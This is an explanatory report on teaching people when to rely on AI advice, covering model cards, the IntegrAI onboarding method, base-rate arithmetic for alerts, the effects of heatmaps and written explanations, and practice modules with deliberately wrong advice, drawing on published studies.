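| AI input | A blurry image | The AI has no clearer view than the user |
| AI output | A prediction, a box around any light it detects and a confidence score | The user can look closely at the box |
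| Training data | Road images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | Accuracy may differ on roads elsewhere |
| Training objective | Detect traffic lights and other objects | Traffic lights are only one of its targets |
| Accuracy by number of traffic lights | More than five: 90%; one to four: 62%; none: 86% | The AI often misses lights when there are few |
| Accuracy by type of scene | No cars: 83%; daytime or overcast: 75%; few pedestrians: 76% | The AI does slightly better on empty roads |

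The figures by number of traffic lights are the most informative, but users cannot apply them directly because they don't know whether an image contains a light. About half of the images did, so an AI that is right on 78% of all images and 86% of those without a light must be right on about 70% of those with one. In 100 images, it would correctly report a light in 35, wrongly report a light in 7, correctly report no light in 43, and miss a light in 15. A "yes" from the AI is therefore right about 83% of the time and a "no" about 74%, so users should look harder when the AI finds nothing. Cai and colleagues found that pathologists needed this kind of translation, but the card leaves it to the user.

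The card has other weaknesses. It breaks down accuracy by type of image only for the AI, so users cannot see where they would do better themselves. Two of the scene figures, 75% and 76%, barely differ from the average. Mozannar and colleagues chose types of image whose accuracy differed significantly from the average, but did not correct for the number of types they had checked, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The figure for human accuracy was also too low for the people who later took part. The card showed a gap of six points between people and the AI, but participants scored 78.5% without the AI, and the AI scored 79.0% on the same task.

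Everyone in these experiments saw the card, so the experiments cannot show whether it helped. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared written information with other preparation. Sixty people played a surveillance game alongside a computer-controlled aircraft. Some first read a six-page description of it, some played a practice round with it, and the rest had only basic instructions. Those who read the description adopted good strategies fastest but became so cautious that they missed high scores. Those who practised worked out much of the same information and experimented more, but felt they understood the aircraft's inner workings less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the description with practice. Their aircraft followed fixed rules and acted on its own, so the result may not apply to software that advises a doctor or caseworker.

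### How IntegrAI finds weak spots and teaches them

The categories on the card came from labels that the images already had. Mozannar and colleagues developed a method called IntegrAI that instead searches for groups of similar cases in which people should change how they use the AI. This is a stricter aim than finding the AI's errors. Teaching people to ignore the AI in some group of cases would be useless if they already ignore it there, and harmful if they would do even worse alone.

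The method begins by recording people's behavior. In the traffic-light task, 25 people judged images alone and then with the AI's answer. Pressing a button to use that answer counted as relying on the AI. For 400 images, the researchers then had both a person's own answer and a record of whether that person had relied on the AI. They used these data to train statistical models that estimated how people would behave on the remaining images.

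Next, a neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions, and the AI's answer adds a further coordinate. A region is the set of cases that lie close enough to a chosen point:

‖w ∘ (x − c)‖ < γ

Here x is the position of the case, c is the centre of the region and γ is its radius. The scaling w gives each coordinate a weight, and ∘ multiplies each difference by its weight. A coordinate with a weight near zero hardly affects whether a case belongs to the region.

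In a made-up example, a map has two coordinates, darkness and traffic, each running from 0 to 10. A region on this map could be centred at darkness 9 and traffic 2, with a radius of 2 and weights of 1 for darkness and 0.5 for traffic. An image with darkness 8 and traffic 4 has weighted differences of 1 and 1 from the centre, so its distance is about 1.4 and it falls inside the region. An image with darkness 6 and traffic 2 is at a distance of 3 and falls outside. The region covers dark roads with little traffic, and it allows less variation in darkness than in traffic.

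Suppose 20 of the 400 images fall inside it, and people's answers look like this:

| Who is right | Images | Images where people rely on the AI | Errors with the present habit | Errors if people ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Only the AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 11 | 5 |

The gain of a rule is the number of errors it would prevent compared with the present habit. Ignoring the AI in this region has a gain of 6. Always using it would produce 13 errors, a gain of −2, so the region gets the rule "ignore the AI". Under this rule, people would get one image wrong where they had rightly relied on the AI.

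The algorithm tries many centres, radii and weights to find the region with the largest gain, within limits on size and consistency. A tiny region would rarely come up at work, and a huge one would be too vague to teach. A region is consistent if the same rule is best for most of its cases. In one test, Mozannar and colleagues required a region to hold between 1% and 20% of the cases, with at least 80% consistency and a gain of at least 2. The invented region holds 5% of the cases. It is 90% consistent because ignoring the AI is at least as good as using it in 18 of the 20 images. After accepting a region, the algorithm assumes that people will follow the new rule there and searches for the next region.

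A language model then describes the region in words. It drafts a sentence from the captions of 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it. The algorithm finds the outside case that best fits the sentence and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model uses these counterexamples to revise its draft. In one example, the region consisted of highways at night without cars. The first draft mentioned only highways at night in various weather, because captions rarely mention that something is missing. After the algorithm found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, the language model added the lack of traffic to the description.

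Each region becomes one lesson. The user judges an example from the region, with the AI's answer available, and learns whether their own answer and the AI's were right. The user then reads the rule and the description, sees how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and can look through more of its images. At the end, the user repeats every lesson in which the first answer was wrong.

### What the lessons did

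Mozannar and colleagues tested this training with people recruited online. The traffic light experiment had four groups of 50 people, and each person judged 20 images per condition. A second experiment used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, a language model behind ChatGPT at the time. When an answer fell into a known region, some participants also saw a recommendation next to it on whether to use it.

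| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI and the card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| The same, plus recommendations without lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus simpler lessons from another method | 80.4% | Not tested |

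On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points according to these averages, or 5.2% in the paper's summary. This was statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), and the standard errors imply that the true effect could be from about 2 to 9 points. People who had taken the lessons also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

People who took the lessons used the AI's answer on 25.5% of the images, compared with 16.5% without lessons. Greater reliance alone cannot explain their improved accuracy, because the AI and the people were about equally accurate, and using the AI's answer more often at random would have left accuracy near 79%. They must have become better at choosing when to use the AI's answer or at spotting traffic lights. The experiment does not show how much each contributed, because nobody tested the trained people without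 the AI, and Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often people followed right and wrong advice.

The simpler lessons gave users examples to attempt and feedback on their answers, but no rules or descriptions. The examples came from regions that a different method had found. These lessons did not raise accuracy significantly, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that familiarity with the task was not the whole explanation. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance.

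The rules were also vague. One region's description, "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", along with traffic and signs, would fit almost any photograph in the set. People probably learned more from the examples and feedback than from the wording.

On exam questions, the lessons had no measurable effect. Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by about 5 points and added 6 seconds per question. The evidence for this harm (p = 0.10 after correction) is weaker than the evidence for the benefit on traffic lights. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* presents the harm as a general result, but on traffic lights, people with only recommendations did slightly better than people with neither recommendations nor lessons. In the article, Mozannar suggests that recommendations alone confuse people, and that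 people also dislike being told what to do. The experiments did not test this explanation.

Recommendations did not help trained people either. On traffic lights, people who received both lessons and recommendations used the AI's answer on 66.5% of the images, and their average accuracy was lower than that of people who received only lessons.

### Why the exam lessons had no effect

One possible reason is that people could answer only about half of the exam questions alone. Someone who learns to distrust the AI on statistics still has to answer the statistics question, and the AI's answer may be more likely to be right than their own, even in one of its worst subjects. Mozannar and colleagues mention this gap in ability as a likely cause. They also note that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer the question, which may have warned even people who had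 no training. Both reasons are plausible but untested. Testing the second would require a group that saw the answers without the explanations.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested some other explanations in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They first checked whether GPT-3.5 had weak spots worth teaching, counting a subject as a weak spot if the model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. All five mathematics subjects and two of the health subjects qualified.

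The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these known weak spots from the model's errors. A second language model rated how well each description matched the true subject, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. On the exam questions, IntegrAI's descriptions averaged between 2.4 and 3.1, and a description that scored 3 often left out something important. A much simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, did better, scoring about 4.5 for mathematics and 3.5 for health. Poor descriptions may therefore have weakened the original lessons, but confirming this would require teaching people the better descriptions and measuring their decisions.

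Stringham and colleagues also questioned the outcome measure, because a person can correctly see that the AI is likely to fail and still get the question wrong. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from the original experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large.

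This shows that people can learn something from such descriptions, but some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the questions again, because participants saw the same questions twice and there was no untrained group for comparison. The training also made some predictions worse. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have relied on descriptions for questions the descriptions did not fit. A caseworker who has learned that a system is weak on "complex families" could make the same mistake.

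### Lessons that users miss

Even a good rule helps only if users learn it. The prostate cancer assistant's onboarding included a weekly reminder during the eight-week study. Of the 17 pathologists who answered questions about it afterwards, nine mentioned the rule about grade groups 1 and 2. With the AI, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the others. Without the AI, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pathologists who remembered the rule seem to have gained more from the AI, but they may have paid more attention to it generally. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and do not claim that the rule caused the difference.

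A similar split appeared in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022), the predecessor of IntegrAI. The researchers asked participants to write the rules themselves. Participants answered questions about short passages and could let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so the researchers knew what people should learn.

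The participants worked through nine teaching examples. After each attempt, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw a list of typical words and two contrasting examples, one just inside the region and one outside it. Finally, they wrote a rule for when to use the AI. Of the 50 people who had this training, 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was a specific group of musicians. The other 11 wrote rules that made no sense to the researchers.

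People who wrote accurate rules scored about 9 points higher on a 100-point measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. This could partly be because careful people write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. Overall, the trained group scored 58.2 and the untrained group 57.6. The untrained group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and the trained group could not. The trained group did better on the questions they answered themselves but worse on the ones they left to the AI. Because so many people had failed to find the rules, Mozannar and colleagues later designed IntegrAI to write the descriptions for them.

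Training can also explain how a system works without teaching where it fails. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested tutorials on recognising fake hotel reviews, with 480 people in each of three experiments. Each tutorial used written guidelines, ten example reviews or both. In the examples, colours marked the words that a statistical model associated with fake or genuine reviews. For example, the model associated "Chicago" with fake reviews, probably because people who invent a stay mention the city instead of specific places.

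After the tutorials, people classified about 60% of reviews correctly without help, slightly more than people with no tutorial. People who had a tutorial and also saw coloured words in the reviews they were judging got about 70% right, while the model got more than 85% right. In a small pilot study, people said they could not remember all the guidelines and did not understand why certain words mattered. 90% of people found the combination of guidelines and examples useful, but it worked no better than the other tutorials.

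The model happened to be right on all ten tutorial examples, so people could learn its patterns but never saw those patterns lead to a wrong answer. For example, "Chicago" might be part of a comparison in a review of a New York hotel, and a user who had learned only the pattern would repeat the model's mistake.

### Newer language models and software updates

A language model's failures are harder to map than a traffic-light detector's. IntegrAI needs many similar cases with answers that are clearly right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that people use the same model for very different tasks. A summary of a child's case file may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one visit that matters. Someone would have to decide whether that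 summary counts as wrong before placing the error in a region.

Better models also leave fewer common failures to teach. Stringham and colleagues compared models on 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they required, excluding one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier. GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the problems wrong in five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a newer model that has since been replaced, had only one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A lesson on that skill would give GPT-4o users less to remember, but it would not cover almost 89% of the model's errors.

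A lower threshold would bring more of those errors into the lessons, but the advice to avoid the AI would then be wrong more often. Even at the threshold Stringham and colleagues used, the AI can be right in two cases out of three, so avoiding it there improves accuracy only for people who would be right more often than that on their own. If a system is right 90% of the time even in its weakest area, it makes more sense to teach people to check its answers there than to ignore them.

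A software update can make a useful lesson harmful. After a switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, at most one of the five warnings about mathematics would still meet the threshold, and users who kept following the others would reject many right answers. In the invented traffic-light region, suppose an update makes the AI right on 17 of the 20 images instead of 7. People who still ignore the AI get 15 right, two fewer than if they used it, even though the same lesson prevented six errors before the update. An update may also introduce errors that no lesson covers.

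Mozannar told MIT News that training has to change as the AI changes. An automatic method makes this easier. The developers could run the new version on the stored images and keep the answers people gave without help. But they would need new records of when people rely on the AI, because the old ones reflect habits people formed with the previous version.

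## Can users be taught to interpret scores, confidence values and explanations?

Onboarding prepares users for types of cases. When a caseworker opens a referral, the screen usually also shows information about that specific case, such as a risk score, a confidence value or a reason for the recommendation. A caseworker who interprets this information correctly has extra evidence about whether the advice is right for that case.

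### What a score refers to

Suppose the software in the invented child-protection office gives a family a score of 0.8. The worker can do little with that number without knowing what it predicts (for example, another referral within twelve months) and which data it is based on (perhaps earlier referrals, but not what the caller has just described). *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a tool. One is what the model predicted and how its developers defined that outcome. Another is which decision the tool should change, because a nurse who is told only that it "predicts deterioration" doesn't know what to do differently.

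Even a familiar outcome such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can be hard to define. Many hospitals use software that warns of it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at three hospitals where reviewers agreed in only 36% of cases on when the patient's sepsis had begun. Two tools that both predict "sepsis within 12 hours" may therefore be predicting different outcomes.

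A score is calibrated if the predicted events happen about as often as the scores imply. If a score predicts another referral, for example, about 80 of every 100 families scored 0.8 should have one. If only 50 do, the scores are too high, and workers who trust them will overestimate the risk. No worker can discover this from a handful of families, so the office has to record outcomes and compare them with the scores. It also has to repeat the comparison, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that models get worse as patients, record-keeping and clinical practice change. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for telling families apart, as they would be if the software gave every family the office's average rate.

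Unlike a risk score, a confidence value is supposed to be the chance that the AI's answer is right, so a risk of 0.05 can go with a very confident "no". Some displayed confidence values are not probabilities of being right. One screen in the fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) showed the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. The researchers had derived that figure from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If it were a calibrated probability, "True" would be the more likely answer.

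Participants in that experiment used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty.

### Thresholds and base rates

Much software issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. The proportion of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive.

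Suppose a hospital uses a tool on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have a condition. The tool flags 90% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| **No alert** | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts are right, or about 15.5%. This share is the positive predictive value, and the general formula is

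positive predictive value = sb / [sb + (1 − t)(1 − b)]

where s is the sensitivity, t the specificity and b the base rate. The same tool is right about 99.8% of the time when it stays silent, and 90% of the time overall. A user who hears "90% accurate" and applies that to an alert will be badly wrong.

If 20% of the patients had the condition, about 69% of the same software's alerts would be correct. The hospital could instead raise the threshold. If that lowered sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 98%, there would be 14 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so about 42% would be correct. The tool would miss six patients instead of two. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed case is, and users should know who chose the threshold and why.

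The pattern appears in real software too. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of tools that look for bleeding in the skull, estimates that 40 to 50% of alerts for unselected emergency patients are false. In typical emergency departments, fewer than 2% of scans without an alert contain a bleed.

### Teaching with counts of people

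Medical experts also find this arithmetic hard. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a breast cancer problem of this kind. People tend to mistake the sensitivity for the chance that a positive result is right, or to ignore the base rate.

Natural frequencies, such as those in the table above, give counts of people instead of percentages. They make the problem easier but are far from a complete solution. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial with 329 medical and psychology students, found that 36.2% worked out the predictive value correctly from natural frequencies, compared with 21.6% from odds and likelihood ratios, which express the same information.

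Teaching people to make the conversion themselves has produced larger gains. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) describes a 2001 experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which almost nobody could solve the problems before training. Afterwards, people who had learned to put the percentages into a formula got about 60% right, compared with 75 to 90% for people who had learned to draw grids or trees of counts. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to around 20%, while the group that drew grids or trees remained accurate.

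The formula group did much better, at about 70%, when the researchers paid for correct answers, and some of those participants said they had reviewed the material to earn the bonus. Part of the advantage of natural frequencies may therefore be that people remember them without reviewing the material.

Very short lessons may be little better than practice alone. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 laypeople a brief text lesson, a brief animated lesson or more problems. All the problems already used natural frequencies. As the title indicates, repeated exposure did about as well as the lessons.

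A fuller course can still be short. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* describes a one-hour session for groups of up to 20 medical students. The students draw tree diagrams of counts for tests from their current coursework, using real figures for accuracy and prevalence. An employer could run the same exercise with its software's alerts, as long as it knows the base rate among its own cases.

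These experiments measured whether people could calculate a percentage, not whether they then handled alerts better. A nurse who knows that 15.5% of alerts are right still can't tell which 18 of the 116 are real, but has a reason to treat an alert as a prompt to look at the patient and not as a diagnosis. Knowing the percentage may also make false alarms less surprising. This matters because frequent false alarms erode trust and make clinicians slower to respond, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

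### What the common explanations show

Software may also display an explanation for its output. The three common kinds answer different questions.

| Kind | Example | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions or words | A coloured patch on an X-ray (a heatmap) | Which parts of the input seem to have affected the output most | What the software detected there, or whether it is a sign of disease |
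| Feature weights | "Three earlier referrals: +0.2" | How much each item raised or lowered the score | Whether the record is correct, or whether the item causes the outcome |
| Written reasons | A paragraph arguing that a car is overpriced | An argument for the answer, sometimes with facts the user can look up | Whether the software reached the answer that way |

Highlights and weights are usually estimates. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes one common method, which removes or hides part of the input and measures how much the output changes. Scoring words one at a time can miss an effect that depends on a combination of words, such as the same name appearing in both a claim and the evidence for it.

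Sun separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it matches what the model computed, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them do their task. An explanation can have one of these without the others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that even a perfectly accurate account of how a model reached its answer rarely helps with a single decision, because the user needs to know whether the answer is right.

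### Heatmaps and a biased model

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice when a model was plainly using the wrong evidence. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

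Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73%. The next six cases came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each AI prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

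| Change from the 73% baseline | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

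One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap pointed to low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia. The researchers had meant the heatmaps to be obvious, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem and ignore the prediction. Jabbour explains in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

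Some clinicians may not have noticed that the patch was in the wrong place, or may have noticed without knowing what that implied. Others may have understood the problem but still found the prediction plausible. The study does not distinguish between these possibilities. It compared people with and without heatmaps but did not test lessons in reading them, so a lesson might help. Participants were also answering a web survey about written cases, and may have looked less closely than they would at a patient's bedside.

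Heatmaps add little to better models too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that could easily be due to chance.

### Written reasons can persuade without informing

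Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first studied guidelines and examples of good praise, then made their judgments without AI, with GPT-4's answer alone, and with its answer plus written reasons, highlighted words or both. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the items.

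Written reasons made people more likely to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. When tutors saw only the answer, they accepted wrong advice 66% of the time and rejected right advice 21% of the time. When they also saw written reasons, they accepted wrong advice 75% of the time and rejected right advice 16% of the time. The rates for people recruited online changed in the same direction. In both groups, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 0.4 with the answer alone and 0.35 with written reasons, as calculated from these averages.

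The AI did not cause all of those wrong answers. On the items it got wrong, people working without it gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, so these were evidently hard cases. Tutors also took longer with the written reasons, spending about 10 seconds on each item compared with 6 seconds when they saw the answer alone. Highlighting took just as long to read as the written reasons and had no significant effect on either kind of error. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and every group scored below the AI's 80%.

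A study of a newer model found much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. People followed right advice 69.9% of the time without written reasons and 74.6% with them. They rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. Reasons raised accuracy by about three percentage points, mainly because people agreed more often with software that was usually right.

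Some participants also saw separate AI assessments of the photographs and the technical details. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so disagreement did not make the advice more likely to be wrong. Participants nevertheless treated agreement as a reason to follow the advice, and they did not change their decisions when the assessments conflicted. Seeing the separate assessments lowered their rate of rejecting wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

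### Checking what a language model writes

Users need a separate lesson on language models because these models can write a fluent reason for almost any answer. Sun points out that a readable, persuasive reason may still not match how the model arrived at its answer. The same concern applies to chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its steps before answering, so reading those steps may not show a user whether the model reasoned soundly.

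The claims in the text are a better target because users can check them against evidence. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one item was the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model rated this "False", with the explanation that someone had cut a quotation short and that the original went on to mention a good site repaying the energy "in three years or less". A user can look for that sentence in the source. Its absence would reveal an error, but if it is there and has the meaning the explanation gives it, it supports the verdict, however the model reached it. Omissions are harder to find because there is no sentence to look up, so the user also has to read the surrounding passage.

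Warren and colleagues gave 208 people, none recruited as professional fact-checkers, eight claims and two evidence documents for each. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty. The documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, only 10 to 28% of people clicked them.

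The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI. Across the three groups, people followed its correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and its wrong ones 35.7% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.0, well above the values in the tutor experiment. Easy access to evidence may explain the higher d′, but the experiment cannot prove this because every group had the documents and choosing "more research" carried no penalty.

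One warning sign was that only 55% and 57% of participants in the two groups with written reasons opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the control group. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the evidence. Participants also tended to trust documents that contained statistics, even though they did not know who had written the documents. A lesson on checking would have to cover the quality of the source as well as whether the quoted words appear in it.

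### When checking becomes cheaper

These results fit an idea that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without checking it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

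In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. Its accuracy was usually about 80%. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. The drawn route measurably reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were very tedious to solve by hand, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were hard to follow and worked no better than no explanation.

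The researchers then made errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

All the participants first practised with the AI, including on mazes where it was wrong, and learned immediately whether their answers were right. The researchers added this practice because people in a pilot study had behaved erratically without it. So the drawn routes worked for people who already had some training in using them, and the experiments cannot show how well the routes would have worked without that training.

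Fok and Weld found a similar pattern in 29 earlier tests of explanations. They judged that the explanation let users verify the AI's answer in only five. In all five, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence value without an explanation had worked as well. However, Fok and Weld sorted the tests after the results were known, and maze solutions and trivia answers are easier to verify than most professional judgements.

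Newer results mostly support the idea that explanations help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. A tutor can read a short comment about as fast as the AI's argument about it, and a car buyer cannot look up the "reasonable" price. Neither kind of written reason made checking easier, and neither helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The fact-checking documents did make checking easier, and people used them. Jabbour's heatmaps fit the idea less clearly. They made it easy to see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but they did not show whether the patient had pneumonia, so the clinician still had to make the diagnosis independently.

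The tutors accepted more wrong advice when they saw written reasons. The effort of checking could explain why those reasons didn't help, but not why they made things worse, so persuasion must also play a part. A course that teaches people to read explanations more carefully could lead them to accept more wrong advice if the explanations are persuasive and users cannot check them.

Caseworkers cannot verify many risk scores when a decision is due, because the outcome is months away. They can still check what went into the score. If the explanation lists three earlier referrals, the worker can open the file and see whether all three were about this family. If one was about the neighbours, the worker has a definite reason to set the score aside. The experiments here did not test this habit, but it takes a minute to teach.

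## Does practice on realistic cases with wrong advice help users catch errors?

A caseworker can open a file and check three referrals in a minute, but they have little reason to do so if they have never seen the software give wrong advice about a family. Situational modules are meant to provide that reason. In these training units, users decide realistic cases from their own job. In some of the cases, the trainer has deliberately inserted wrong advice, called a seeded error.

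Experiencing system failures during training helps people catch them, and it helps more than being told that failures happen. However, most of the evidence comes from engineering students in control-room simulations, who mainly learned to catch the kind of failure they had experienced.

### The steps of a module

1. The user receives the information they would have at work, without any advice.
2. The user writes down a first judgement and how sure they are of it.
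3. The AI's advice appears, looking as it does in the real software.
4. The user makes a decision and gives reasons, including the evidence for and against the advice.
5. The user learns immediately whether the advice was right and how the case turned out.
6. In a debrief, a trainer and the users discuss what could have revealed the error and what they would check next time.

A user's judgement before seeing the advice shows whether the advice changed anything and whether the user could have handled the case alone. But answering first may make some users defend their own answer against good advice.

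Feedback matters in this kind of practice because a planted error that nobody corrects could teach users to make it themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people worked with an AI system that repeatedly made the same mistake. The participants kept making that mistake after the AI's help had stopped.

### A sepsis alert that does not fit the patient

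An invented module for doctors on a surgical ward presents a 74-year-old woman with a history of heart failure who had a hip replacement yesterday. Her heart rate is 112, she is breathing 22 times a minute, and her white cell count is slightly raised. Her temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level are normal. She is alert, her wound looks clean, and she says her hip hurts badly. The drug chart shows that she missed her last dose of pain relief.

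The doctor writes "pain, 80% sure" and plans to give the missed dose and repeat the measurements in half an hour. Then an alert appears, which the trainer has deliberately made wrong. It shows a sepsis risk of 0.82, lists the heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count as the main reasons, and recommends antibiotics and a large volume of intravenous fluid.

The doctor then has to decide and fill in three boxes: what supports the alert, what contradicts it, and what to check in the next few minutes. In a good answer, the doctor notes that the alert contains only three numbers they had already seen, and that pain and recent surgery could explain them. Nguyen and colleagues note that the clinical signs of sepsis are nonspecific. The patient's clear head and normal blood pressure count against the alert. The doctor asks for a blood test for lactate, which is often raised in severe sepsis,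 and the result is normal.

A reasonable decision is to give the pain relief, hold back the fluid and antibiotics for now, repeat the measurements in half an hour, and ask a senior colleague to examine her, since a blood clot or bleeding can also speed up the heart. Accepting the alert could harm her. Nguyen and colleagues report concern about giving fixed volumes of fluid to patients whose heart and lungs have little reserve.

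The feedback shows that her heart rate fell to 86 after the pain relief and that no infection appeared. In the debrief, a doctor who started the fluid explains which part of the alert was persuasive. A doctor who dismissed the alert without checking anything also discusses that decision, because a patient with the same three numbers could have had sepsis.

For that reason the module needs other versions of the same patient.

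| Version | At the bedside | Software | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alert | In pain, alert, normal lactate | High risk | Check, then set the alert aside |
| Right alert | Newly confused, mottled skin, high lactate | High risk | Act on it quickly |
| Missed case | Newly confused, mottled skin, high lactate | No alert | Notice the illness without a prompt |
| Right silence | In pain, alert, normal lactate | No alert | Treat the pain |

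A doctor who always follows the software fails two of these versions, and so does one who always does the opposite.

### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice, such as a doctor giving a fluid that the system wrongly recommended. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Training that reduces one kind does not necessarily reduce the other.

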